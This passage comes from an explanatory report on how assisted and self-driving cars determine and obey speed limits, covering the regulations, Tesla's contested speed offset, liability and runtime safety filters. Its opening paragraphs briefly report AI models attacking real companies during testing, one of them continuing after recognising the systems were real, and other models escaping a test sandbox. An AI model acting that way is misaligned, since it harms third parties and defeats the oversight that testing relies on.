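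Unlike the car at the motorway junction, the models had an action that was acceptable in both situations. They could have stopped to ask, and at most they would have lost a test result. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which concerns whether the models pursue the goals they should. It also considers their initial assumption arguably reasonable. This is a fair account of how the runs began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7 after it had recognised that the systems were real. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it had concluded about its surroundings. It also cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

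A boundary enforced by the network does not depend on how the agent interprets its surroundings. If the network blocks every outgoing connection except those on an approved list, an agent that mistakes a real company for a simulated one still cannot reach it. A security specialist quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* argued for this reason that authorisation has to be part of the infrastructure. Similarly, a locked gate keeps a car out of a closed street whether or not the car's camera can read the sign.

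Someone still has to check that the test environment is isolated. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines had internet access until the review in July, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand could have prevented the incidents. Even an isolated environment can be breached. Nine days before this disclosure, OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from one by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

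## The limit the law sets and the limit the system believes

When a car speeds because it has the wrong limit in memory, a traffic court and a vehicle regulator can reach different conclusions. The court compares the car's speed with the actual limit. The regulator decides whether the manufacturer may sell the system, and its rules often use the system-determined limit, which is the one in the car's memory, so the car may still comply with them.

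In its introduction to UN Regulation No 171, which covers Level 2 systems, UNECE explains that "the system shall" marks something the system must always do, including in every relevant test, while "the system shall aim to" marks something it should generally do but which may not always be appropriate or achievable. In the regulation's original version, the system "shall aim to determine" the speed limit for its current lane, but it "shall" keep the car at or below the current maximum speed. That maximum is either set by the driver or taken from the speed limit the system has determined.

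Suppose a parked van hides the sign at the entrance to a 30 km/h street, and the car drives on at 48 km/h because its stored limit is still 50 km/h.

| Requirement | Limit it refers to | Does the car comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim to determine the limit for the current lane | Actual | Probably |
| Display the limit continuously | System-determined | Yes, it shows 50 |
| Stay at or below the current maximum speed | Driver-set or system-determined | Yes |
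| Signal to the driver when the car exceeds the limit | System-determined | Yes, no signal is due |
| Give no assistance above the country's highest limit | National law | Yes |

These clauses set no minimum accuracy. Only the first requirement concerns the limit on that street, and one missed sign hardly proves that the system was not aiming to find it.

The rule is worded this way for a practical reason: an approval authority can check on a test track that a car stays within the speed limit it has stored. Checking that the car will identify the limit correctly on every street in every country is impossible, so an unconditional duty to obey the actual limit would either keep all such systems off the road or go unenforced. The drawback is that poor perception can loosen the restriction, because a car that has stored a limit of 50 and misses a 30 sign may continue assisting at 50.

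The regulation does not stop a driver from speeding with the system on. On a 50 km/h road, the driver can set a maximum of 60, and the car must show a visual signal when it exceeds 50. If the next sign gives a limit of 30, the maximum must fall to 30 automatically, although the manufacturer may let the driver reject the change. Paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 forbids a default offset, a setting that would automatically place the maximum above the system-determined limit, so a driver cannot choose in advance to speed on every road.

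The rules on system boundaries, the conditions within which the system is designed to assist, also allow for imperfect sensing. The system "shall aim to detect" these boundaries. If it cannot detect one, the manufacturer must document the gap and convince the authority that it does not affect safe operation. A manufacturer might exclude standing water more than 5 cm deep, document that its cameras cannot measure depth, and argue that the driver will notice the water and slow down. This is more realistic than a duty to detect everything, but many such justifications will depend on the driver.

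Euro NCAP uses the stricter standard in its safety ratings. Its test protocol defines the speed limit as the maximum legal speed for the vehicle at the location, at the time and in the circumstances in which it is driving. Under that definition, a car is wrong if it displays 50 outside a school while a limit of 30 is in force, even if it made the best possible use of its data. Euro NCAP can be this strict because the manufacturer only loses points for a mistake, whereas an approval authority would have to refuse the car.

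### How the EU tests speed assistance

Under the EU's rules on intelligent speed assistance, the warnings and the speed control depend on the perceived limit, but the approval test also checks how often that limit matches the legal one. The European Commission lets manufacturers use signs, maps and transmissions from roadside equipment to determine the limit.

The signs used to test recognition must meet national standards for design, size and position. The road test is one of the few that measure the gap between the legal limit and the system's. To pass, the system must have the correct limit for 90% of the distance overall and 80% on each type of road, but Thatcham's tests showed that a car can pass and still be wrong at a quarter of the changes in limit.

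The rules also permit some errors outright. Where the limit depends on the region, a manufacturer may use the one that is more common across the country. A car in Brussels with no sign to read could therefore assume Belgium's usual town limit of 50 km/h instead of the city's 30 km/h.

The car may sometimes have no perceived limit. It must then indicate this to the driver with a separate signal, and if it displays an assumed limit, it must put a question mark beside the number. This is a simple way to warn drivers not to trust the display, and it would be useful in Level 2 systems too. UN Regulation 171 requires a continuous display of the limit, but its clauses on speed limits do not require any indication of doubt.

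Drivers can override speed assistance by pressing the accelerator, or switch it off, completely or in part, until they next start the car. Manufacturers had to report the share of driving time or distance with the system switched on, and how often drivers kept to the perceived limit or overrode it. These figures can show whether drivers tolerate the system, but not whether an overridden limit was correct. A driver who ignores a false reading of 60 on a motorway is recorded as overriding the limit, just like one who speeds past a school.

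The car may switch speed assistance off by itself when an automated system controls its speed, monitors the road and responds to it. A Level 2 system would not normally qualify, because the driver still has to monitor the road and respond.

### The dispute over Tesla's speed settings

The ban on default offsets became important in 2026, when Tesla sought approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in Europe. Two of the system's functions could take the car above the speed limit it had detected. Speed Offset let the driver raise the maximum speed by up to 50%. Contextual Max Speed adjusted the maximum speed to the surroundings, including the speed of other traffic.

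On 10 April RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system and stressed that the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control. RDW used an exemption for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show such technology is at least as safe as the rules require.

The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, but other member states could recognise it. EU-wide approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population, to vote for it in a technical committee. TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the Danish road authority, a rejection would end the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it after six months.

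A vote in favour would also affect other manufacturers, because the European Commission would then have to start adapting the rules to the new technology. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected to this in a letter of 30 April, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). The group argued that a closed committee would in effect be deciding future policy on assisted driving, and asked for a public discussion first.

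On the same day, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the committee, recommending a vote against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. It argued that letting automated systems speed systematically could undermine the law and the expected safety benefits of automation. Estonia shared the concern about speeding but recognised the Dutch approval because it considered the driver ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority took a similar view of the driver's role.

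In June, RDW defended its decision after questions in the Dutch parliament. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 RDW test runs and data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. RDW compared cars using the system with recent Teslas without it, and concluded that strict monitoring of the driver made the system at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. It added that nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

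That distance is too short to show much about fatal crashes. At five deaths per billion kilometres, roughly the Dutch rate, ordinary traffic would cause about 0.1 deaths over 24 million km. RDW's statement also omits how often the cars exceeded the actual limit. A comparison of overall safety can support an exemption, but it does not settle whether the exemption covers speeding.

According to Mannes's *Un groupe de sécurité exhorte l'UE à rejeter le système FSD*, ETSC argued in September that Speed Offset directly breached the ban on default offsets and that Tesla had not asked for an exemption from it. ETSC also objected to Contextual Max Speed. According to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, it accepted that a car may work out the limit from the road layout, markings and infrastructure, but not from the speed of other cars. It did not claim that this feature breached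 the UN regulation as clearly as Speed Offset did.

On 6 October, Germany's transport minister announced an agreement with Tesla to limit the offset to 10% and promised to support rapid approval across the EU. RDW approved the change on 3 November, as Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reported. The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because Germany considered the old name misleading.

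UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* describes a further update. The driver must scroll a control upwards to separately confirm a maximum speed above the displayed limit, and the speed-limit sign on the screen pulses red when the car exceeds that limit. By then, ten other countries, including Finland, had recognised the Dutch approval.

The committee had still not voted by 1 December, when ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date. The eleven countries that allow the system, plus Germany and Italy, which has also called for rapid approval, have a little under half of the EU's population. Tesla would need more support even if all 13 voted in favour. Sweden still wanted no excess at all, and France cited speeding in towns as a reason not to recognise the approval, according to Lautier, in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*.

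### Should a car be able to exceed the limit it has read?

Tesla's best argument for the offset is that the system may read a speed limit that is too low, so the driver needs some flexibility to stop the car from travelling too slowly. Traficom reports this as the current justification. However, the offset also raises the maximum speed when the system has read the limit correctly.

| Actual limit | System-determined limit | Maximum with a 50% offset | Maximum with a 10% offset |
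|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 50 km/h, after missing a sign | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 120 km/h | 60 km/h, from an exit sign | 90 km/h | 66 km/h |

The 50% offset reduces the danger on the motorway, but the car is still 30 km/h below the limit. On the street where it has missed a sign, the same setting allows two and a half times the legal speed. A 10% offset barely helps on the motorway, so the November change removed most of the benefit Tesla claimed along with most of the danger. A driver can correct a low reading without a standing offset by pressing the accelerator.

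Tesla also argues that a car driving exactly at the limit could disrupt traffic when everyone else is going faster. The UN regulation gives this argument some support, since it includes a requirement that the system "shall aim to avoid disruption to the flow of traffic". But the system is sometimes allowed to miss this requirement, whereas it must always stay below the current maximum, so the maximum should take priority if the two conflict.

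Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026) quotes ETSC's reply that Contextual Max Speed lets a car use other drivers' violations to justify its own. This is a good objection in towns, where traffic moving at 45 km/h is weak evidence of whether the limit is 30 or 50 because many drivers exceed a limit of 30. The problem would grow as more cars used the function, since more of the surrounding cars would also be copying the traffic.

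The argument is weaker for large errors on fast roads, such as when the car applies an exit's 60 sign to the motorway. A designer could use traffic speed to reject such a reading but not to raise a plausible limit, so traffic could never justify driving at 45 in a 30 zone. After rejecting a reading, the car would fall back on the map or ask the driver.

According to InsideEVs, Tesla holds that the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. Traficom points out that people can already exceed the limit in any car, including with cruise control. It views the system positively overall and says it often makes safer decisions than a human driver. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that delaying approval will cost lives. Even if the system prevents enough crashes that a little speeding may be acceptable, Tesla could offer the same system without the offset, so its safety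 benefits are not a reason to keep that function.

Traficom was more worried about how much people would speed. Drivers in Finland speed very often, so it expected they might also speed very often with the system. A driver in an ordinary car has to keep choosing to speed, while an offset carries that choice over to the next road.

Whether the 10% version complies with the UN regulation depends on what "default" means. An offset that returns to zero at every start is arguably not a default, and the separate confirmation makes it more like the driver-set maximum that the regulation allows. But if the driver chooses 10% once and the car applies it to every new limit for the rest of the trip, the offset still does much of what the ban was meant to prevent.

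The compromise doesn't help when a car has misread the limit. In Johanna.be's tests in Brussels, the offset was already at zero, and the car drove too fast because its system-determined limit was too high. The ban on all offsets that Sweden wants would not have changed those results.

### When no driver has to supervise

Once a system drives without supervision, its manufacturer can't rely on a driver to notice what the sensors miss. The rules on boundaries therefore become much stricter, and the system has to anticipate when it will leave its operational design domain.

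UN Regulation No 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If such a system has a boundary's location in advance, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that the car could still stop before the boundary if the driver did not respond. The system must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it starts to stop the car. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m in that time, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 163 m. The system therefore needs the boundary's location at least 524 m ahead, which in practice means having it on a map.

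When an unexpected event occurs, the system must request that the driver take over, but only once it has detected the event. A car that fails to detect that it has left its design domain will not make this request, and the rules can address that failure only through testing before approval and monitoring afterwards.

The laws of Germany, Britain and California differ on who is responsible for a violation, but in all three places a person supervising a Level 2 system is the driver and pays the speeding fine.

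In Germany, a person who switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver but may turn their attention away from the road. They have to take over when the system prompts them, or when the conditions for using it obviously no longer hold. A fine for speeding requires intent or negligence. If the car speeds because the system misread a sign while the driver was lawfully reading a newspaper, either would be hard to prove. The case would be different if the car drove through a village at 100 km/h, because the driver should have noticed.

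Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires the vehicle itself to comply with traffic rules. Its keeper, the person or company that runs it, must appoint a technical supervisor who can switch the system off remotely but need not watch it constantly. If the vehicle misreads a limit and nobody has been negligent, there may be no one to fine. An injured person can still claim compensation, because the keeper is liable for harm the vehicle causes, regardless of fault.

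Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 transfers responsibility more explicitly. When an approved system is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. They still have to insure the car and take over when properly asked. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers for how the system behaves to the regulator, which can fine the company, order changes or withdraw its authorisation. The government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

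The Act also allows for occasional traffic infractions, because a vehicle drives "legally" if its risk of committing one is acceptably low. One misread sign would therefore not disqualify a system, but frequent misreadings would. This standard resembles the chance constraint, applied to a whole fleet instead of a single decision, although the Act does not specify how low the risk must be.

Until recently, California had a gap in how it enforced traffic law against driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no human driver. Since July 2026, an officer has been able to give the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The notice is not itself a fine, but it also goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. For a large operator this is a much greater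 threat than a ticket, as Waymo found when the department barred it from the state's freeways.

### Does a misread limit excuse the violation?

An honest mistake about the speed limit usually does not excuse a human driver. Speeding is a strict liability offence in Britain, so a court can convict a driver who honestly believed the limit was higher, except when the authority has failed to put up the signs that the law requires. In Germany, liability depends on whether the driver was negligent, but failing to notice a clearly visible sign normally counts as negligence.

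A driver who trusted a Level 2 system's displayed speed limit is in much the same position. The driver must check the road under both the manual and the law, and relying on the car's reading is no better an excuse than relying on a passenger's. Accepting that excuse would also let drivers benefit from choosing a car that reads signs badly.

But the display affects how carefully people check. UNECE relies on the driver to make up for a system's incomplete compliance with traffic rules, but also warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less they may supervise it. The Ford team assumed that a supervising driver would miss 40% of failures. At that rate, if a system is wrong at 10% of limit changes, the car will keep the wrong limit at 4% of them. It may be fair to fine the driver for these errors, but the manufacturer could have predicted them, and fining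 the driver gives the manufacturer little reason to improve the system.

The case for excusing a driverless car is strongest when nobody could have known the limit. If a van hides the only sign and no map contains the limit, a careful human would make the same mistake. Punishing the company would not improve its software, and the company could rule out such violations only by making its cars drive at the lowest possible limit everywhere.

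This excuse becomes weaker with repetition. The operator may not be to blame when the first car in its fleet passes a hidden sign. By the hundredth car, the operator has had many chances to compare its cars' records with the official limit, and it can correct the error for the whole fleet at once. A human driver cannot learn from the mistakes of a hundred strangers on the same street. A reasonable rule would stop excusing the error once the operator could have found and corrected it.

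Another objection to excusing even the first car is that the manufacturer decides how sure its system must be before it drives at the higher limit. If the manufacturer accepts a 1% chance of speeding on each street to save passengers time, it has chosen the overall rate of violations, even though each one may be an accident. A penalty based on that rate, as British law would allow, is therefore more appropriate for a manufacturer than a separate argument about every sign.

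None of this should affect whether an injured pedestrian receives compensation, because the harm is the same whether the software missed the sign or ignored it. Under German law, a vehicle's keeper is liable without fault. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Deciding who was at fault also requires a record of the speed limit the system had determined at the time. The EU's speed assistance rules make this harder because, to protect drivers' privacy, they forbid the system from continuously recording, keeping or transmitting data about specific cases of speeding, except where its own operation or other EU vehicle rules require it. If a driver blames a false reading, the driver and the manufacturer may both be unable to prove what limit the system displayed, unless another system in the car stored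 it.

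## Making a learned controller obey a limit it knows

A car may store the correct speed limit, measure its own speed and position exactly, and still break the limit. The Waymo car that detected flood water, slowed, and drove in anyway had much the same problem. A learned controller has no line of code that caps the car's speed at the stored limit, so engineers have to train it to comply or put a separate component between it and the accelerator.

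### Compliance through training

Engineers train many driving networks to match the recorded behaviour of human drivers. People speed, so the network will too, and it can speed more often than they do. Suppose half the drivers on a street with a 30 km/h limit drive at 30 and the other half at 40. A network trained to minimise the squared error in its speed will minimise it by driving at the average, 35 km/h. It then breaks the limit on every trip, although only half of the drivers did.

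Engineers can delete the recordings in which drivers sped, but they need the actual limit for every recording to find them. Even then, the network may not learn to use the limit. Drivers mostly match the traffic ahead, so a network can predict their speed well from the car in front and give the stored limit almost no weight. An engineer can check for this by replaying the same camera images with the stored limit changed from 50 to 30 and seeing how much the planned speed changes.

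In reinforcement learning, the engineer scores the controller's behaviour, for example by rewarding progress and subtracting a penalty for speeding. Suppose a simulated car gains one point for every second it saves on a 500 m street with a limit of 30 km/h. Driving at 50 km/h takes 36 seconds instead of 60, which gains 24 points. If the penalty is half a point for each second spent above the limit, the car loses only 18 points, so the controller learns to speed. At one point per second it loses 36, and speeding lowers its score. But if the designer later adds a 20-point bonus for collecting a passenger on time, and the car can only be on time by speeding, then speeding gains 44 points and raises the score again.

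A controller trained with any fixed penalty for speeding will still speed whenever that gains it more points than the penalty takes away. A very high penalty can teach the controller to stand still, because early in training it is bad at holding its speed and loses too many points when it moves.

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit separate from the reward. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. The constrained version looks for the controller that will

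maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *b*,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t*, *c*ₜ is a cost for breaking the limit, *b* is a budget that the designer chooses, and E stands for the average over all trips. If the cost is 1 for every second above the limit, a budget of 1 allows an average of one second of speeding per trip. Two very different controllers can meet it:

| Controller | Speeding on each of 99 trips | Speeding on the 100th trip | Average per trip |
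|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| B | 0 s | 100 s | 1 s |

Controller B might spend those 100 seconds driving past a school, and the formula gives no reason to prefer A.

Learning algorithms often meet the budget by adjusting the penalty automatically, raising it while the controller is over budget on average and lowering it when the controller is under. The designer then does not have to guess the right penalty. The controller still breaks the limit while it is learning, so this training should be done in a simulator.

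The designer could bound the worst trips instead of the average. A rule that the worst 1% of trips may average no more than two seconds of speeding would exclude controller B. Setting *b* to zero is stricter still, because costs are never negative and a single violation would push the average above zero. However, engineers can only estimate the average from a finite number of trips. If a controller completes 1,000 simulated trips without speeding, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. For a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day, that would mean about 300 trips with a violation every day, even if the real streets matched the simulated ones.

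### Checking each action before the car carries it out

A runtime filter checks the controller's actions regardless of what the controller has learned. An early version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on running machines. It pairs a complicated controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A decision module lets the complicated controller act only if the simple one could still take over safely afterwards.

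Suppose a learned controller is driving at 50 km/h towards a closed road, and the simple controller only brakes, at 3 m/s². The simple controller needs 32 m to stop the car. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car travels another 1.4 m between checks, so the module has to switch controllers about 34 m before the boundary. Engineers have to prove that the simple controller works, but they don't have to analyse the learned one.

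A shield is a runtime filter that an algorithm generates from a written rule. The engineer states the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold over time, and supplies a simplified, finite-state model of the car and its surroundings. The algorithm treats driving as a game against an opponent who controls everything the car does not, such as when a traffic light changes. It marks every state from which the opponent could force a violation, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. Scarbro and Mangal's filter for the robot on the grid used a related, probabilistic method.

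A shield may have to act before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the rule is "never enter a junction on red" and the yellow light lasts two seconds. At 50 km/h, the car needs 32 m to stop but covers only 28 m during the yellow. If the light turns yellow when the car is 30 m away, the car can neither stop in time nor reach the junction before red. The shield must therefore slow the car while the light is still green. With a three-second yellow, the car would cover 42 m, so it could always either stop in time or reach the junction before red.

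Shields become impractical when the model needs too many states. Ten quantities with 20 possible values each give about 10 trillion combinations. Shields are therefore better suited to coarse decisions, such as whether to enter a junction, than to steering.

Barrier functions deal with continuous quantities such as distance and speed. Let *d* be the distance to a boundary and *u* the speed towards it. The distance itself can serve as the barrier function, since it is positive until the machine reaches the boundary. It falls at the rate *u*, and the designer restricts that rate to

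*u* ≤ *αd*,

where *α* is a constant. With *α* = 0.5 per second and *d* = 20 m, the machine may approach at no more than 10 m/s. At 10 m it may do 5 m/s, and at 2 m only 1 m/s. If it starts at distance *d*₀, its distance after *t* seconds is at least *d*₀e^(−*αt*), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

The filter passes on the controller's proposed speed if it is below *αd* and otherwise replaces it with *αd*. At 20 m, a proposed speed of 8 m/s is left unchanged, while 12 m/s is reduced to 10 m/s. When the machine also steers, or several limits apply, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

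This simple rule works only if the machine can change its speed as fast as the formula requires. A car following it at 10 m/s, 20 m from the boundary, must first brake at *αu*, or 5 m/s², although steady braking at 2.5 m/s² would also stop it at the boundary. A better barrier function for a car is *d* − *u*²/(2*a*), the distance left after braking to a stop at *a*. With *a* = 3 m/s², it allows almost 11 m/s at 20 m and never requires braking harder than 3 m/s².

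The same idea works for a speed limit that starts at a known place. If the limit *L* begins *s* metres ahead, the car can slow down in time as long as its speed *v* satisfies *v*² ≤ *L*² + 2*as*. Ten metres before a 30 km/h zone, the car can travel at up to 41 km/h.

### What a filter assumes

Simplex, shields and barrier functions can all give mathematical guarantees, but only if certain assumptions hold.

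| Assumption | Example of how it can fail |
|---|---|
| The filter has the correct limit, speed and distance | The camera places the stop line 5 m too far away |
| The machine responds as the model predicts | On ice, the brakes give 1 m/s² instead of 3 |
| The machine starts where compliance is still possible | A parked van hides a 30 sign until the car is 5 m away |
| The filter's rules can all hold at once | A red light requires hard braking when a lorry is close behind |
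| A safe fallback is always available | A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air |

Engineers can partly solve the first problem by adding a margin to the barrier function for errors in the estimated distance. The last problem is the hardest to remove for machines that must keep moving. A drone approaching the edge of its permitted area can turn away, but at 20 m/s with a 30-degree bank, its turning circle has a radius of about 71 m. It has to start turning at least 71 m from the boundary, and the area it turns into has to be clear.

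A filter can also affect what the controller learns. If engineers train the controller with the filter on and no penalty for interventions, training gives it no incentive to slow down by itself. It may learn to drive at every boundary until the filter brakes, which is legal but unpleasant. A small penalty for each intervention discourages this, and the filter still intervenes when the controller would cross a boundary despite the penalty.

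### Writing a traffic rule as a formula

A filter needs a precise rule. "In a 30 zone, never exceed 30" becomes

G(*z* → *v* ≤ 30),

where G means "at all times", *z* means "the car is in a 30 zone", the arrow means "implies" and *v* is the speed in km/h. A computer can check this formula at every moment of a trip, but only if something tells it whether *z* is true. Nothing in the formula says what a zone looks like.

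That information has to come from perception or from a map that depends on localisation. Let *ẑ* be the system's own answer to the question of whether it is in a zone. The filter can then enforce only

G(*ẑ* → *v* ≤ 30).

If the car misses the zone sign, *ẑ* is false. The second formula then holds at any speed, so the car can satisfy it at 48 km/h while breaking the first. To derive the legal formula from the enforceable one, engineers also need G(*z* → *ẑ*), meaning that the system detects a zone whenever the car is in one. If this condition and the enforceable formula both hold, the car obeys the law. False alarms do not affect this conclusion, because wrongly detecting a zone only makes the car drive too slowly.

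The formula can also measure how far a car stayed under the limit or went over it. The margin for a trip is the smallest value of 30 − *v* while the car is in a zone. A car that drives at 28 km/h throughout has a margin of 2, while one that mostly drives at 20 but briefly reaches 34 has a margin of −4. Engineers can train a controller to increase this margin. Because it is a minimum rather than an average, a long stretch of good driving can't make up for one bad moment.

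Most traffic rules are harder to define precisely than a speed limit. When researchers at the Technical University of Munich formalised German motorway rules in 2020, they had to decide what counted as braking abruptly without a reason. A programmer needs a number for "abruptly" and a list of acceptable reasons, and a court might disagree with either.

Exceptions make the formula depend even more on perception. A driver must stop at a red light unless a police officer waves the traffic through, so the condition for stopping becomes "the light is red and no officer is directing the car to proceed". If the software mistakes a pedestrian's wave for an officer's signal, the formula can allow the car to drive through a red light.

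Rules can also conflict. Waymo's school-bus violations happened because a rule against impeding priority vehicles overrode the rule to stop for a bus with its lights flashing. In 2019, engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, proposed handling conflicts with what they called a rulebook. It ranks the rules by importance and measures how badly a planned path breaks each one. Of two paths, the better one is the one with the smaller violation of the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. Designers can also leave some rules unranked against each other, but then there may be no single best path.

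Suppose a fallen tree blocks the car's lane, and a solid line separates that lane from an empty oncoming lane. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, not crossing solid lines second and making progress third.

| Option | Collision | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | Yes | 0 m | None |
| Go round the tree | No | 1 m | None |
| Wait | No | 0 m | Until someone removes the tree |

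If the rulebook ranks the solid line above progress, the car waits indefinitely, because no delay can outweigh crossing the line by even a centimetre. If the designer reverses that ranking, the car will cross solid lines to save a second. A sensible designer would write an exception for a stationary obstacle with a clear oncoming lane, but the car then has to distinguish a fallen tree or an abandoned van from the last vehicle in a queue.

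The ranking at least makes the designer's choice visible. An investigator can read in a rulebook that making progress ranks above not crossing solid lines. The same preference would be spread over millions of parameters in a network that learned it from human drivers.

### Networks that turn images into a path

A single network that turns camera images into a planned path may contain no written traffic rules, but a filter can still check that path. Tesla described version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in early 2024, as this kind of network for city streets and said it replaced more than 300,000 lines of code.

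A planned path usually consists of points that the car should reach at fixed time intervals. If the points are 6 m and half a second apart, the planned speed is 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. In a 30 km/h zone, a filter can keep the shape of the path and move the points to about 4.2 m apart. It must then check the slower path for collisions, because a gap in traffic that the original path relied on may have closed by the time the car gets there.

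Speed limits are among the easiest rules to enforce in this way, because the filter needs only the path and the limit. To keep the car from running a red light, the filter also needs the position of the stop line and the state of the light for the car's lane. To keep the car out of oncoming traffic, it needs the direction of each lane. If the filter gets this information from the same network that plans the path, one mistake can affect both. For example, if the network misclassifies a red light as green, it will plan to drive on and the filter will not block the plan.

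Many networks also produce intermediate outputs, such as the lights and lanes they have detected, which engineers can use for training or for the driver's display. A filter could use these outputs too. But the planned path may not depend on them, so the display might show a red light while the network plans a path through it.

Benchmarks for these networks have begun to include more traffic rules. The second version of NAVSIM, from 2025, scores planned paths using recordings of real traffic. A path that runs a red light scores zero, and driving against the traffic also lowers the score. However, the benchmark does not score compliance with speed limits, and it ignores any violation that the human driver in the recording also committed. That exemption is reasonable when the driver crossed a line to get round a parked lorry, but it also removes the penalty for bad habits that the network copied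 from people.

Road tests in 2025 and 2026 measured compliance more directly, but they usually measured perception and response together. In Queensland, a driver had to intervene at more than 90% of time-restricted limits, but that figure alone doesn't show why. The Brussels test is more informative because the group also recorded the limit the Tesla displayed. The car usually kept to that limit even though it was wrong, so its controller seems to have responded to the limit it was given.

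### The US investigation of Tesla's traffic violations

The largest public collection of cases comes from an investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas with Full Self-Driving ("Supervised" or "Beta"). NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed.

Many of the reports concern red lights. In 18 complaints and one media report, drivers described cars that did not stop fully, did not stay stopped, or failed to detect and display the light correctly. Six crash reports describe cars that drove into a junction on red and collided with other vehicles, and four of these crashes injured someone. Twenty-two reports describe cars that entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn into a road the wrong way. Eleven describe cars that went straight on from a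 turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. Some complaints appear in more than one group.

Tesla had already recalled about 363,000 vehicles in February 2023, in part because the system could drive straight through a junction from a turn-only lane.

By December 2025 the number of reports had grown. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, gives the latest official breakdown.

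| Type of report | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to NHTSA | 44 | 62 |
| Crash reports that companies must file | 11 | 14 |
| Media reports | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 58 | 80 |

Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, compared the 62 complaints with October's 58 incidents. This greatly understates the increase, because the 58 already included crash and media reports. The total of 80 reports may cover fewer than 80 separate violations, since two reports can describe the same event.

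The counts also don't measure how often the system breaks the law, because many drivers who correct a mistake in time will never report it. NHTSA asked Tesla how far cars had driven with the system on, which would help in calculating a rate. The letter also added railway crossings to the alleged defect. It does not list speeding, although NHTSA had said in October that it might consider other types of violation.

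Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. That month, the company reported that it still had to review 8,313 records by hand and could process about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). The records came from a keyword search and many were unrelated to traffic violations, so the number is not a count of incidents. The agency moved the deadline for this part of the answers to 23 February. It later gave Tesla until 9 March to provide video and vehicle logs (NHTSA, 2026) and until 13 April to describe its design changes (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records another partial extension on 20 March.

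Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall. Digital Trends' October overview, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), mentions no upgrade to this investigation, but reports that in March NHTSA upgraded a separate one, into how the system performs in poor visibility, to the next stage.

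### Which step failed?

At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop. Sina claims that this led investigators to suspect the system's decisions rather than its recognition of the light, but NHTSA's opening document contains no such conclusion. A car could have stopped for a red light and then mistaken another lane's green arrow for its own signal, which would be a failure of perception, or it could have recognised the red light throughout and driven off anyway.

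Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the place contributed, such as the position of the lights or an error in the map. NHTSA understands that Tesla has acted to fix the problem there, but the document does not include details of what the company changed.

The December letter asks for data that could settle many of these cases. For each crash, Tesla has to provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. It must state what the system perceived, whether this was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map and what movement the system planned. For a car that entered a junction on red, the answers would point to different failures:

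| What the system perceived | What it planned | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Go | Perception, or a conflict with the map |
| Red | Go | Response |
| Red | Stop | Carrying out the plan |

The second row is less conclusive if one network produces both the perceived signal and the path. The record may show that one part of the network detected a red light, but not whether the path depended on that part.

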